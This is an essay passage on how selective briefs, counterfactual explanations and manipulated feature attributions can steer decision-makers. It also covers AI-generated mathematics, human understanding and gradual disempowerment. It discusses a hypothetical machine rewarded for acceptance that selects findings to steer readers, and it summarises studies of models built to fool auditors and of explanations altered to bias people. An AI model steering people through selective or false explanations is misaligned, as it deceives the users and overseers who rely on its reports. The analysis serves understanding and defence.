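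In the model, the judge knows how the investigation works and reasons perfectly, so the flags don't fool the judge. They change the decision in 60 of the 100 cases but don't make the judge right more often. Without the flags, the judge would acquit everyone and be right in 70 cases. With them, the judge correctly convicts 30 people and correctly acquits 40, which is also 70.

This is a serious problem for a machine that reports whatever would change the decision, because it would report all of the prosecutor's flags. Their value of information is still zero, because a decision can change without getting better.

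Readers who demand strong evidence are harder to steer. If the judge convicted only when guilt was at least 90% likely, the prosecutor could get only about three innocent people convicted along with the 30 guilty ones. The health authority is easier to steer because it adopts a treatment that has a one-third chance of working. Suppose only 20 of every 100 new treatments work, so that without evidence the authority would refuse them all. Manufacturers could design trials that pass all 20 effective treatments and half of the 80 ineffective ones. A treatment that passes then has a one-third chance of working, so the authority might adopt all 60. Its payoff would be 20 × 100 − 40 × 50 = 0, the same as if it had refused them all.

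A machine that selects findings would be in the prosecutor's position if its developers had rewarded it for getting its recommendations accepted. To steer readers well, it would need to know what they already believe, which it could learn from their decisions. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who doesn't know how many defendants are guilty, only that the court convicts 40% of them. The guilty share could be as low as 20%, if everyone the court convicts is only just likely enough to be guilty and everyone it acquits is innocent, or as high as 70%. A machine that could match each of its briefs with the decision that followed would have far more information than this prosecutor.

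### Choices inside a true explanation

A lender that explains a refusal has similar freedom. To find the smallest change that would get someone a loan, it must decide how to compare different kinds of change. Barocas and colleagues point out that one lender's data might make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the same job, while a competitor's data might make it $10,000. Suppose an applicant could get a loan from either lender by earning $15,000 more or by staying two more years in their job. On the first lender's scale, the extra income counts as three years, so the smallest change is to stay in the job. On the second lender's scale, it counts as one and a half years, so the smallest change is to earn more, but neither scale reflects which change this applicant would find easier.

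The lender also chooses which outcome to explain. The steps that would get someone a loan at a high interest rate may be quite different from those that would get them a low rate. Barocas and colleagues describe a careful borrower who learns that a higher income would qualify her for a loan, but not that the loan has a high interest rate or that paying off debt might get her a better rate. The lender could explain how to get a rate she chooses, a rate it thinks is good for her, or the rate that makes it the most money, and it could give her a true counterfactual explanation in each case.

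Looking for the easiest change can also hide what mattered most. If a model gives great weight to race but the explanation mentions only income, the applicant may believe that they controlled the outcome. A list of the principal reasons for the decision would be more likely to reveal the model's reliance on race, but less useful as advice.

Developers have usually limited the types of explanation available before a user chooses one. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes several types of counterfactual explanation and finds that nearly all existing methods produce types from a single family. A user choosing among these methods may therefore have less choice than the number of methods suggests.

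How much this matters depends on whether the two sides want the same thing. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* contrasts a company that builds software for diagnosing skin cancer with a bank that refuses a loan. The company wants doctors to understand its software, so it can search the many possible explanations for the most helpful one. The bank expects the applicant to use its explanation against it, so it has a motive to pick whichever is hardest to challenge.

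The bank has many explanations to choose from. With one common type of model, the researchers found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person in the German credit data. A bank can also change the explanations by changing the model. When the researchers tested varied counterfactuals from one model on another that had made the same decision, fewer than half still worked. On a breast cancer dataset, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed only one feature, while a model made of many decision trees had none, although the two were about equally accurate. A bank that wanted to avoid giving simple advice could therefore choose a model for which none exists and defend the choice by citing the model's accuracy.

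### Explanations altered to steer people

Some researchers have misled auditors and users to find out how easy it is. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, built models that seem to treat two groups equally when an auditor searches for how much members of each would have to change to get a better outcome. After a tiny alteration to one group's data, the same search finds much smaller changes that would get its members that outcome.

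The effect was largest on data about violent crime in American communities. Mostly black communities and the others seemed to need about equally large changes to be rated low-risk (scores of 35.7 and 35.3). After the alteration, the score for the others fell to 1.8. Across four search methods and two datasets, the alteration made the required change roughly 2 to 20 times smaller. In one example from the credit data, changing a man's age by half a year was enough. The models were at most about three percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones.

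These models exploit searches that improve an answer step by step and can stop before reaching the smallest change. A search that guarantees the smallest change should be much harder to fool. Slack and colleagues also tested less demanding defences. Starting the search from a slightly randomised point cut the advantage in the crime data from 20 times to 1.2 times, though the model's accuracy fell from 81% to 75%. Limiting the search to fewer features helped too, with little loss of accuracy. The deception relied on knowing how the auditor would search, so an auditor who kept the method secret might be harder to deceive. But Slack and colleagues note that public bodies often publish their tests for good reasons.

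That study had no human readers, but in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) tested whether altered explanations change people's decisions. Participants judged whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a piece of text was biased or toxic. Everyone saw an AI's prediction and a score for how much each feature or word had supposedly contributed to it.

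The researchers recorded how 272 people responded to ordinary explanations and trained a model to predict those responses. They then used the model to choose scores that would push people toward decisions disadvantaging one group, such as women or black defendants. The AI's predictions stayed the same, and the scores still had to support them overall.

The 310 people who saw these scores made less fair decisions than those who saw ordinary explanations. The gap between groups in false positives was significantly wider for income and reoffending, and the gap in false negatives was significantly wider for biased text. The evidence was weaker for toxic text. People rated the altered explanations about as useful, transparent and trustworthy as the ordinary ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally don't detect the manipulation. The ratings are fair evidence for that, although asking participants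 directly whether anything looked wrong would have been a better test.

They then used the same technique to help people by pushing them toward the answer that a combination of human and AI judgement favoured. Accuracy rose significantly in three of the four tasks. The exception was toxic text, where people were already right more than 80% of the time. Again, people didn't rate the altered explanations differently.

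Li and Yin produced both sets of scores without access to the AI whose decisions they were supposed to explain. The helpful explanations were therefore as false as the harmful ones. They still succeeded by Guo and colleagues' standard, which is whether decisions improve. Anyone who adopts this standard should also require that the explanation be true, because a technique that improves decisions by misleading people will work just as well for someone with worse intentions.

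### Giving the choice back to the reader

The obvious remedy is to let the person deciding name the decision, the options and the payoffs, as a military commander does by approving a list of what staff must report. This would solve the school budget problem, because voters who could add a budget of 100 to the ballot would choose it. It would also help the borrower, who could ask what would get her a loan at 8%.

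It would do much less for the judge. The judge's options and payoffs were already clear, and the prosecutor used them to design the investigation. Telling a machine what would change a decision helps it write a better brief if it is honest, but also lets it steer the decision more precisely if it is not. People also can't name options they have never heard of. The authority could ask its machine to add a line or two about any option the machine considered and left out, which might have revealed the year-long test.

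Someone still has to keep the list short. Romer and Rosenthal acknowledge that a controlled agenda always produces a decision, whereas open majority voting may not. Ana, Ben and Chloe could vote forever without settling on a choice if any of them could always call another vote.

A second remedy is to test an explanation by its worst result across many possible payoffs, as Guo and colleagues do. The prosecutor's investigation would do badly on this test. It helps a judge who would convict at a 40% probability of guilt but is useless to any judge who requires at least 50%, while a full investigation would help them all. However, someone must first specify what the uncertainty is about. If the uncertainty is only about whether the treatment works, trying every possible payoff will not reveal that the only factory making the treatment is about to close.

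Competition can be a stronger check. Suppose the prosecutor has a rival, a defence lawyer who can investigate the 60 flagged defendants further and chooses a test that proves the guilt of just one. Of the other 59, 29 are guilty, slightly less than half, so the judge acquits all 59. Convictions fall from 60 to 1, but the judge is right in only one more case, 71 instead of 70. A prosecutor who expects this reply does best to reveal everything from the start, because the defence can't weaken a case that is already certain. The judge then convicts the 30 guilty defendants and nobody else.

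That result requires rivals who want opposite things and can investigate equally well. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* finds that having several informed parties leads them to reveal more in some settings and less in others. Two machines that both benefit from adoption would not check each other. Even true opponents may argue only about the question they are given, as in AI debate, and never mention a better option.

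The remaining remedy is to keep whatever the brief omits open to inspection. This can work even if the authority never looks, because a journalist or a competing manufacturer might. Checking a small random sample can also expose a false claim. If a prosecutor claimed that all 60 flagged defendants were guilty when half were innocent, fully investigating ten chosen at random would almost certainly expose the lie, because the chance that all ten would be guilty is less than one in a thousand.

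For automated decisions, *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* argues that an examiner who can query the system should ignore its explanations and test its decisions directly. This is good advice for an examiner looking for discrimination, who can compare thousands of cases, but an applicant refused a loan still needs to know what to change. An examiner can confirm a counterfactual explanation by rerunning the model, but checking why the bank chose that explanation out of a hundred is much harder. Barocas and colleagues therefore want lenders to disclose at least how they generate explanations. They expect firms to resist disclosing much more, because people who can explore a model freely may learn enough to copy it.

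### When people want someone else to choose

Many people would happily let someone else select what they read. Barocas and colleagues imagine an applicant who sees a lender's complete model, finds it overwhelming, and would rather have a few tailored instructions, even if this means giving the lender more personal information. They compare this to hiring a lawyer. Clients reveal private matters, hand over important decisions and often can't follow the answers they get, yet few would say that having a lawyer makes them less free.

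A lender can also offer several counterfactuals and leave the final choice to the applicant. Wachter and colleagues think this will often be more informative than giving only the closest one. When both sides want the same outcome, as the doctors and the makers of the skin cancer software do, letting the makers choose carries little risk of deliberate steering, though they can still overlook things.

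The comparison with lawyers fails in one important respect, because the law requires lawyers to act in their clients' interests but lenders have no such duty to applicants. To tailor its advice well, a lender would also need to know about an applicant's health, family and plans. If it got this information from social media, people might start choosing or hiding their friends to protect their credit. Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring a legal duty for lenders to give explanations that serve the applicant's interests. Such a duty would make it riskier for lenders to recommend whichever loan earns them the most, but it would not help with options nobody thought of.

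A choice to read less is safest when the reader can easily reverse it. If the authority has asked only for briefs on "adopt or keep", it could occasionally ask an adviser who hasn't seen them to list its options. If the new list includes a year-long test, the authority will know that its usual briefs have been too narrow.

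## Knowing enough to decide and knowing enough to ask new questions

Even if an honest machine writes a brief for the right decision, the reader may face a different one next month. The sentence "the probability that the treatment works is above one third" gives the health authority decision-sufficient understanding, which is just enough to make this one choice well. The authority should adopt the treatment, and nothing else in the trial reports would improve its choice.

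Suppose the manufacturer then raises the price by an amount worth 55 to the authority. Adopting is now worth 45 if the treatment works and minus 105 if it fails, so it makes sense only if the treatment's probability of working is above 0.7. "Above one third" could mean 0.4 or 0.95, so the sentence no longer settles the choice. With the machine's estimate of 0.6, which the brief left out, the authority could work out that adopting would lose 15 on average and that it should refuse.

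The estimate is more useful than the sentence, but it has limits too.

| Question | "Above one third" | "The probability is 0.6" | Full trial records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt at the old price? | Enough | Enough | Enough |
| Adopt at the new price? | Not enough | Enough | Enough |
| Offer it to patients over 80? | Not enough | Not enough | Enough if the trials included such patients |
| Does it weaken a vaccine given later? | Not enough | Not enough | Perhaps enough, if someone thinks to look |

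### What a spare finding is worth

The figure of 0.6 has no value of information for the first decision, because the authority adopts with or without it. It has value only if the calculation includes decisions the authority may face later.

David Kreps (1979) gave the standard account of this in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. Someone who expects to order steak may still prefer a restaurant that also serves fish, in case they feel differently on the night. Kreps proved that if people never mind having extra options, and meet one further consistency condition, they rank menus as if they used this formula:

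value(M) = Σ_s max_{x ∈ M} u(x, s)

M is the menu, s is a mood the diner might be in when ordering, and u(x, s) is how much dish x would be worth to the diner in that mood, weighted by how likely that mood is. Stored evidence works like a menu, because the more of it the authority keeps, the better it can fit its choice to whatever payoffs it has later.

Suppose that half the treatments the machine describes as "above one third" have a probability of 0.6 and half have a probability of 0.9. At the new price, adopting a treatment is worth minus 15 at 0.6 and 30 at 0.9. An authority that kept only the description would adopt them all, for an average of 7.5 per treatment. If it had kept the probabilities, it would adopt only the treatments at 0.9, for an average of 15 across all the treatments, including those it rejected. With a one in five chance of a price rise, keeping the probabilities is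 therefore worth 0.2 × 7.5 = 1.5 per treatment.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied choices that nobody can undo, such as building on wild land. Suppose building now is worth 65, and leaving the land wild will turn out to be worth either 100 or 20, with equal probability. The average is 60, so building is better if the owner must decide now. If the owner will know the answer in a year and could still build then, when building would be worth 63, waiting is worth the average of 100 and 63, or 81.5. The extra 16.5 is the option value of not having built.

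Deleting trial records would also be irreversible, but storage is cheap, so a machine rarely needs to delete anything. Expertise is harder to store. If the authority's last pharmacologist retires without training a successor, the records survive, but there may be nobody left at the authority who knows what to ask about them.

### Questions nobody has conceived

Calculating option value still requires someone to list what might happen. If the authority's model has only two states, "works" and "fails", the authority can't use it to calculate the value of finding out whether the treatment weakens a later vaccine, because neither state includes the effect on vaccines. The model gives this question no value, even if the answer would matter more than everything in the brief.

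Economists call this unawareness. It differs from ordinary uncertainty, in which people know the question but not the answer. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved in 1998 that, given a few plausible assumptions, the standard model of knowledge cannot represent someone who knows some things and is unaware of others. Economists have since built models that can represent such a person.

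In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that people who discover a new possibility should keep the relative odds of the old ones. If the authority learns of the vaccine problem and gives it a probability of 0.1, "works" falls from 0.6 to 0.54 and "fails" from 0.4 to 0.36, which keeps the ratio at three to two. This rule is sensible, but it applies only after the discovery, so the authority can't use it to decide beforehand how much looking for the vaccine problem is worth.

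In 1992 Kreps suggested applying his theory to contingencies that people can't foresee. Someone can prefer a longer menu without being able to name the mood that would make them want the extra dish. In the same way, the authority can reasonably keep records, and people who can interpret them, without knowing which questions will come up. But the theory gives no guidance on how much to spend, and the possibility of unforeseen questions is a weak argument for an official defending a budget.

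In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Cohn (2026) also argues from experience that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. The mathematical question a non-mathematician asks is probably not the one whose answer would help them most, which is why applied mathematics often requires people with different expertise to work closely together. If Cohn is right, a machine could answer the authority's questions perfectly and still leave the authority badly informed.

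### Understanding as an ability

The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that understanding something takes more than having a list of facts. It requires grasping how the information fits together, which lets a person draw new inferences and act on them. The information needn't be strictly true. For example, students understand gases better by imagining molecules that take up no space, although real molecules do.

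*Understanding Why* (Alison Hills, 2016) gives a more exact list of abilities. Unlike someone who has only been told the right answer, someone who understands why a claim is true can follow an explanation of it, explain it in their own words, and work out the claim from the reasons for it. They can also do this in similar cases where the reasons and conclusion are slightly different.

The price rise is such a case. An official who knows only that the probability is above one third can repeat the reason for adopting but can't adapt it to the higher price. Some philosophers, such as Paulina Sliwa, don't think this takes a special ability. She argues that understanding why something is so is just knowing why it is so. But even on her view, the official lacks knowledge that the new decision requires.

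Elgin's and Hills's accounts also suggest that understanding doesn't always need a long explanation. Suppose the machine adds, "The liver has to activate the drug, and it does this less well with age." This sentence would not change the decision to adopt, so a strict filter would remove it. But with it, an official can ask about patients over 80, people with liver disease, and other drugs that the liver processes. One sentence about how something works can lead to more questions than a page of results, so it probably belongs in most briefs.

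### More results, fewer questions

Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist, and Molly Crockett, a psychologist, warned in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They describe three illusions:

- Scientists may think they understand something more deeply than they do, because they confuse what the machine can predict with what they can explain.
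- They may think they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the machine.
- They may think the machine has no standpoint, although it reflects the views of the people who built it and produced its data.

The second illusion is the most serious for someone who relies on briefs. An authority with a thousand accurate briefs may feel it has covered a subject when it has covered only the questions somebody asked the machine. Messeri and Crockett presented an argument rather than experimental results, but researchers have since begun to measure whether AI narrows the topics scientists study.

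*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered about 4.6% less ground on a map that places papers on similar topics close together. A likely reason is that AI works best where data is already plentiful, so scientists who use it gather around the same problems.

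That contraction is small, and because scientists chose whether to use AI, something else about their fields may explain part of it. Most of the papers also predate chatbots. *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in three collections of preprints, researchers who seemed to use language models cited a more varied literature than before. This is more hopeful, but it doesn't show that they asked more varied questions. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) quotes another 2026 study, which found that research ideas from language models have a narrower range than those in human papers and mostly connect existing lines of work.

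These studies support a modest worry. AI seems to make individual scientists more productive and draw them toward similar questions, but nobody has shown that important questions are going unasked as a result. That would be very hard to show, because researchers can't count papers on questions nobody asked.

### Proofs that nobody has read

Mathematics is the clearest test so far of what happens when people have answers they don't understand. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He worked on it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

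*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains how volunteers confirmed the result within a day. The formal statement of the hypothesis was part of Lean's standard library, and experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent programs checked the proof.

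Alpöge did not publish a version for people to read. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports him saying that one would run to about 60,000 pages. A mathematician who absorbed ten pages every working day would need about 25 years to finish it, though Alpöge thinks most of it is probably unnecessary. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don’t even know why the theorem is true".

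Many people who use a result don't need to know why it is true. Lowell Schoenfeld proved in 1976 that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, a standard formula for the number of primes below x is off by less than (√x × ln x) / (8π), for all but small values of x. The formula gives about 1.1 × 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰, and mathematicians now know this estimate is within 3.7 × 10²⁰ of the true number. Anyone who needs this bound can use it without reading Alpöge's proof.

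This is decision-sufficient understanding at its best. Seventeen million lines are reduced to one sentence that anyone can rely on, and the checking programs protect the reader from a dishonest or careless author. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to give people insight. Mathematicians do want insight from proofs, but redefining "proof" to require it doesn't make Schoenfeld's bound any less certain.

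However, someone who knows only that the theorem is true will struggle to extend it. Mathematicians have similar conjectures about families of related functions, and to judge whether the same method could prove them, they have to know why it works for this theorem.

### Generating, verifying and digesting

Panidapu's *A New Consciousness of Mathematics* reports a May 2026 talk in which the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof must be generated, verified and digested before it becomes useful in this wider sense. AI is speeding up generation and verification, while digestion remains, in his words, "subjective and human-paced".

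In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) later divided digestion into smaller steps. First, someone explains the proof clearly. Other mathematicians then absorb it and use it in their own work. Finally, they rebuild it in its most natural form, connect it to neighbouring results and put it in textbooks. Tao considers this last step the most valuable part of the whole process. He calls the backlog of undigested proofs "proof indigestion".

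Textbooks matter to people outside mathematics too. In the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao says that engineers and physicists won't dig through the latest research papers. Someone applying a theorem may need to know only that it is true, but they first have to learn that a suitable theorem exists, usually from someone who understands it.

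A proof can also be too polished to learn from. When people write up a difficult argument, they tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apology or an unusually careful step. Tao thinks these signs help readers see where to slow down. AI often dwells on trivial steps and hurries past the new idea, or presents both as equally easy. A brief may have the same fault if it states an obvious finding and a surprising one with the same confidence.

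Tao suggests that mathematicians shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert talk about it. This rule would give authors a reason to digest their proofs, but it could keep a theorem out of journals when someone needs to know only that it's true. A public registry of machine-checked proofs, which Tao lists among useful new projects, could record such theorems until somebody understands them.

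### The worriers and the optimists

Collas argues that the product of mathematical work is human understanding and that theorems were always a by-product. In his account, people use their understanding to decide what to investigate, and investigating deepens it. Machines can now do much of the investigating. If people stop doing it themselves, Collas expects them to get worse at judging what to investigate, because they maintain that judgement through practice.

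He also argues that producing proofs faster doesn't make people understand them faster. If machines produce 100 proofs a month and people understand 10 of them, then after a year people understand 120 proofs and the backlog is 1,080. If the machines produced 200 a month instead, the backlog after a year would be 2,280, and people would still understand 120.

The backlog itself does little harm if the proofs are safe in a registry. Collas worries more that a flood of results can drive people out of a subject, and he gives an example from before AI. William Thurston proved so many theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, that within a couple of years his colleagues were advising each other to avoid the field. Thurston believed plenty of interesting mathematics remained, but people no longer wanted to work on it.

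Akshay Venkatesh fears that mathematicians will lose the direct experience of understanding, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. He points out that any piece of mathematics can be formulated in infinitely many ways and that people's values guide the choice. In The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, Timothy Gowers worries that fewer people will spend years becoming experts, leaving a vast literature that no human community understands.

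One computer scientist's experience supports both the hope and the fear. In AI fails' *Even more on AI and math*, he describes a problem he posed in 2015 and failed to solve. A colleague in another specialty got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to produce a proof of more than seven pages. The computer scientist found it so hard to follow that he decided it would be easier to prove the result himself. His proof took two pages, and his theorem was slightly stronger. He knew which way to look because he knew the answer, but he doubts he could have found his proof without years of work on related problems. He also doubts he would have done that work if he could have pressed a button and waited an hour.

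Optimists think machines will give people more to understand. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Daniel Litt imagines a library that contains every possible proof, and says his job there would still be to try to understand things. Ravi Vakil told Quanta Magazine that an AI proof of a simple case was so clear that his team could see how to approach a much more general one.

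Researchers can also build on machine proofs quickly. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that had been open since 1946. According to The Decoder, researchers adapted the proof's main technique within a week and disproved another major conjecture. Collas himself thinks AI is excellent for training intuition, because a student can now test an idea in an afternoon instead of spending months on the wrong question.

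These successes depended on experts who could recognise a useful idea. Whether mathematics keeps producing such experts depends partly on what the field rewards. Panidapu quotes a friend's remark that "theorems are currency", meaning that they earn mathematicians jobs and prizes. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate*, proposes giving people academic credit for original explanations of why an idea is natural, as they now get for new proofs. That change would be easy to make, and it would reward the work that machine proofs have made scarce.

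### Asking for more later

The obvious reply to these worries is that people don't have to understand things in advance. They can ask the machine when a new question arises, and it can also raise questions they have missed.

This reply works for a change like the price rise. The authority will notice the new price, ask for the probability and get the answer, 0.6, within seconds. If it can get the figures again for free, they lose their value of 1.5. The authority does need the machine to keep its records and remain available and honest, but it would need that for most of its decisions anyway. So the changed threshold is a good reason to keep the evidence, but a weak reason to make officials learn more today.

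The reply is weaker when understanding takes longer to build than the decision allows. If the treatment starts harming patients and the machine's advice seems wrong, the authority may have only a week to judge it, which is too short to learn the pharmacology. People also ask for more only if something seems odd to them, and an official who has never thought about how the drug works may see nothing odd in a cluster of liver complaints.

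Machines can help with questions that nobody has thought of. In 2025 mathematicians asked AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, to find examples that made a certain quantity as large as possible. AlphaEvolve produced the examples, and when the mathematicians studied its program, they noticed high-dimensional cubes inside a structure that mathematicians had examined for 50 years. Quanta Magazine quotes one of them, Jordan Ellenberg, as saying that they had asked for something else and had not expected the cubes.

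Machines may soon notice new questions too. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) objects that Tao's stages begin only once there is something to prove. Alan Turing's 1936 paper began earlier, when he saw that a clerk following a rulebook could be treated as a mathematical object. Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, in a report quoted in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (Tao, 2026), expects people to remain essential for identifying promising questions.

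Such predictions have held up poorly this year. In April, Quanta Magazine quoted Tao comparing AI to small jumping robots that were "nowhere near the Mount Everests of math", and the Riemann hypothesis was settled seven months later. The published tests of how well models ask useful questions, such as CruxBench, show only modest skill, but they cover older models. An argument for human understanding shouldn't depend on the claim that machines will never ask good questions.

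A better argument is that someone still has to choose among the questions. If a machine suggests 500 things the authority hasn't considered, the authority needs some way to decide which ten to pursue. If it always lets the machine pick, the machine sets its agenda. Collas accepts that machines may come to propose their own definitions and says that people must still recognise the good ones. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians are severely misaligned. Tao (2026) explains in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that they object to companies using open problems as benchmarks. Mathematicians may not learn much from a problem that makes a good benchmark.

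The authority's officials don't all need to study pharmacology, but they do need a few colleagues or independent advisers who know the subject well enough to be surprised. These people need regular practice on real cases, including some that the machine could have handled faster. Briefs can help a little, since people who saw explanations aimed at their likely mistakes later made better choices on their own, but reading briefs can't replace years of work in the field.

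### Approving every step

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry from single organisations to whole societies. It starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas. If AI can do this work better or more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to respond to human wishes.

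This can happen without any machine rebelling. A company that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't, and a government may feel the same pressure from its rivals. The losses also reinforce each other. People who earn less have less political influence, and a government that depends on AI companies for revenue may be slow to regulate them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could eventually become impossible to reverse and lead to catastrophe, even if every step seemed reasonable at the time.

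Decision-sufficient briefs fit this story uncomfortably well. The health authority could approve a thousand correct recommendations and still end up with no staff who could run a hospital system without the machine. No brief would mention this loss, because no single decision hinges on it. Like the four bad trial reports, these decisions reveal a problem only when considered together, but they are spread over many years.

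The best answer available is that well-designed AI would warn people. If each person had an adviser that really served their interests, it could point out the trend and suggest what to do. Much therefore depends on whether advisers tell people things they didn't ask about. But a warning helps only those who can act on it. A company whose AI explains that handing over control is bad for humanity may still hand it over for fear that its competitors will do so first.

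Another answer is that people can keep power without doing the work. Shareholders control companies they couldn't run, and retired people vote. Laws could give everyone a share in the wealth that AI produces. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that such rights have lasted partly because governments needed the cooperation of the people who held them. Political scientists have long argued, though not unanimously, that governments with large oil revenues answer less to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them.

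No measurements support the argument's central claim. Nobody knows how much of a government's good behaviour comes from needing its citizens and how much from law, habit or conscience, so nobody can say how far people could withdraw from work before that behaviour got worse. Better understanding alone would not prevent the outcome, since people who understood everything but had no leverage could see their position more clearly but not change it. Still, people who understood too little to notice the trend would have no reason to use whatever leverage they had left.

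Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have in each part of society, and strengthening it where it is falling. The health authority could start small by having its staff make a few real decisions each year without the machine, then comparing the results with what the machine would have recommended. If the staff do worse every year, the authority is losing an ability, and none of its briefs would have included advice to keep it.
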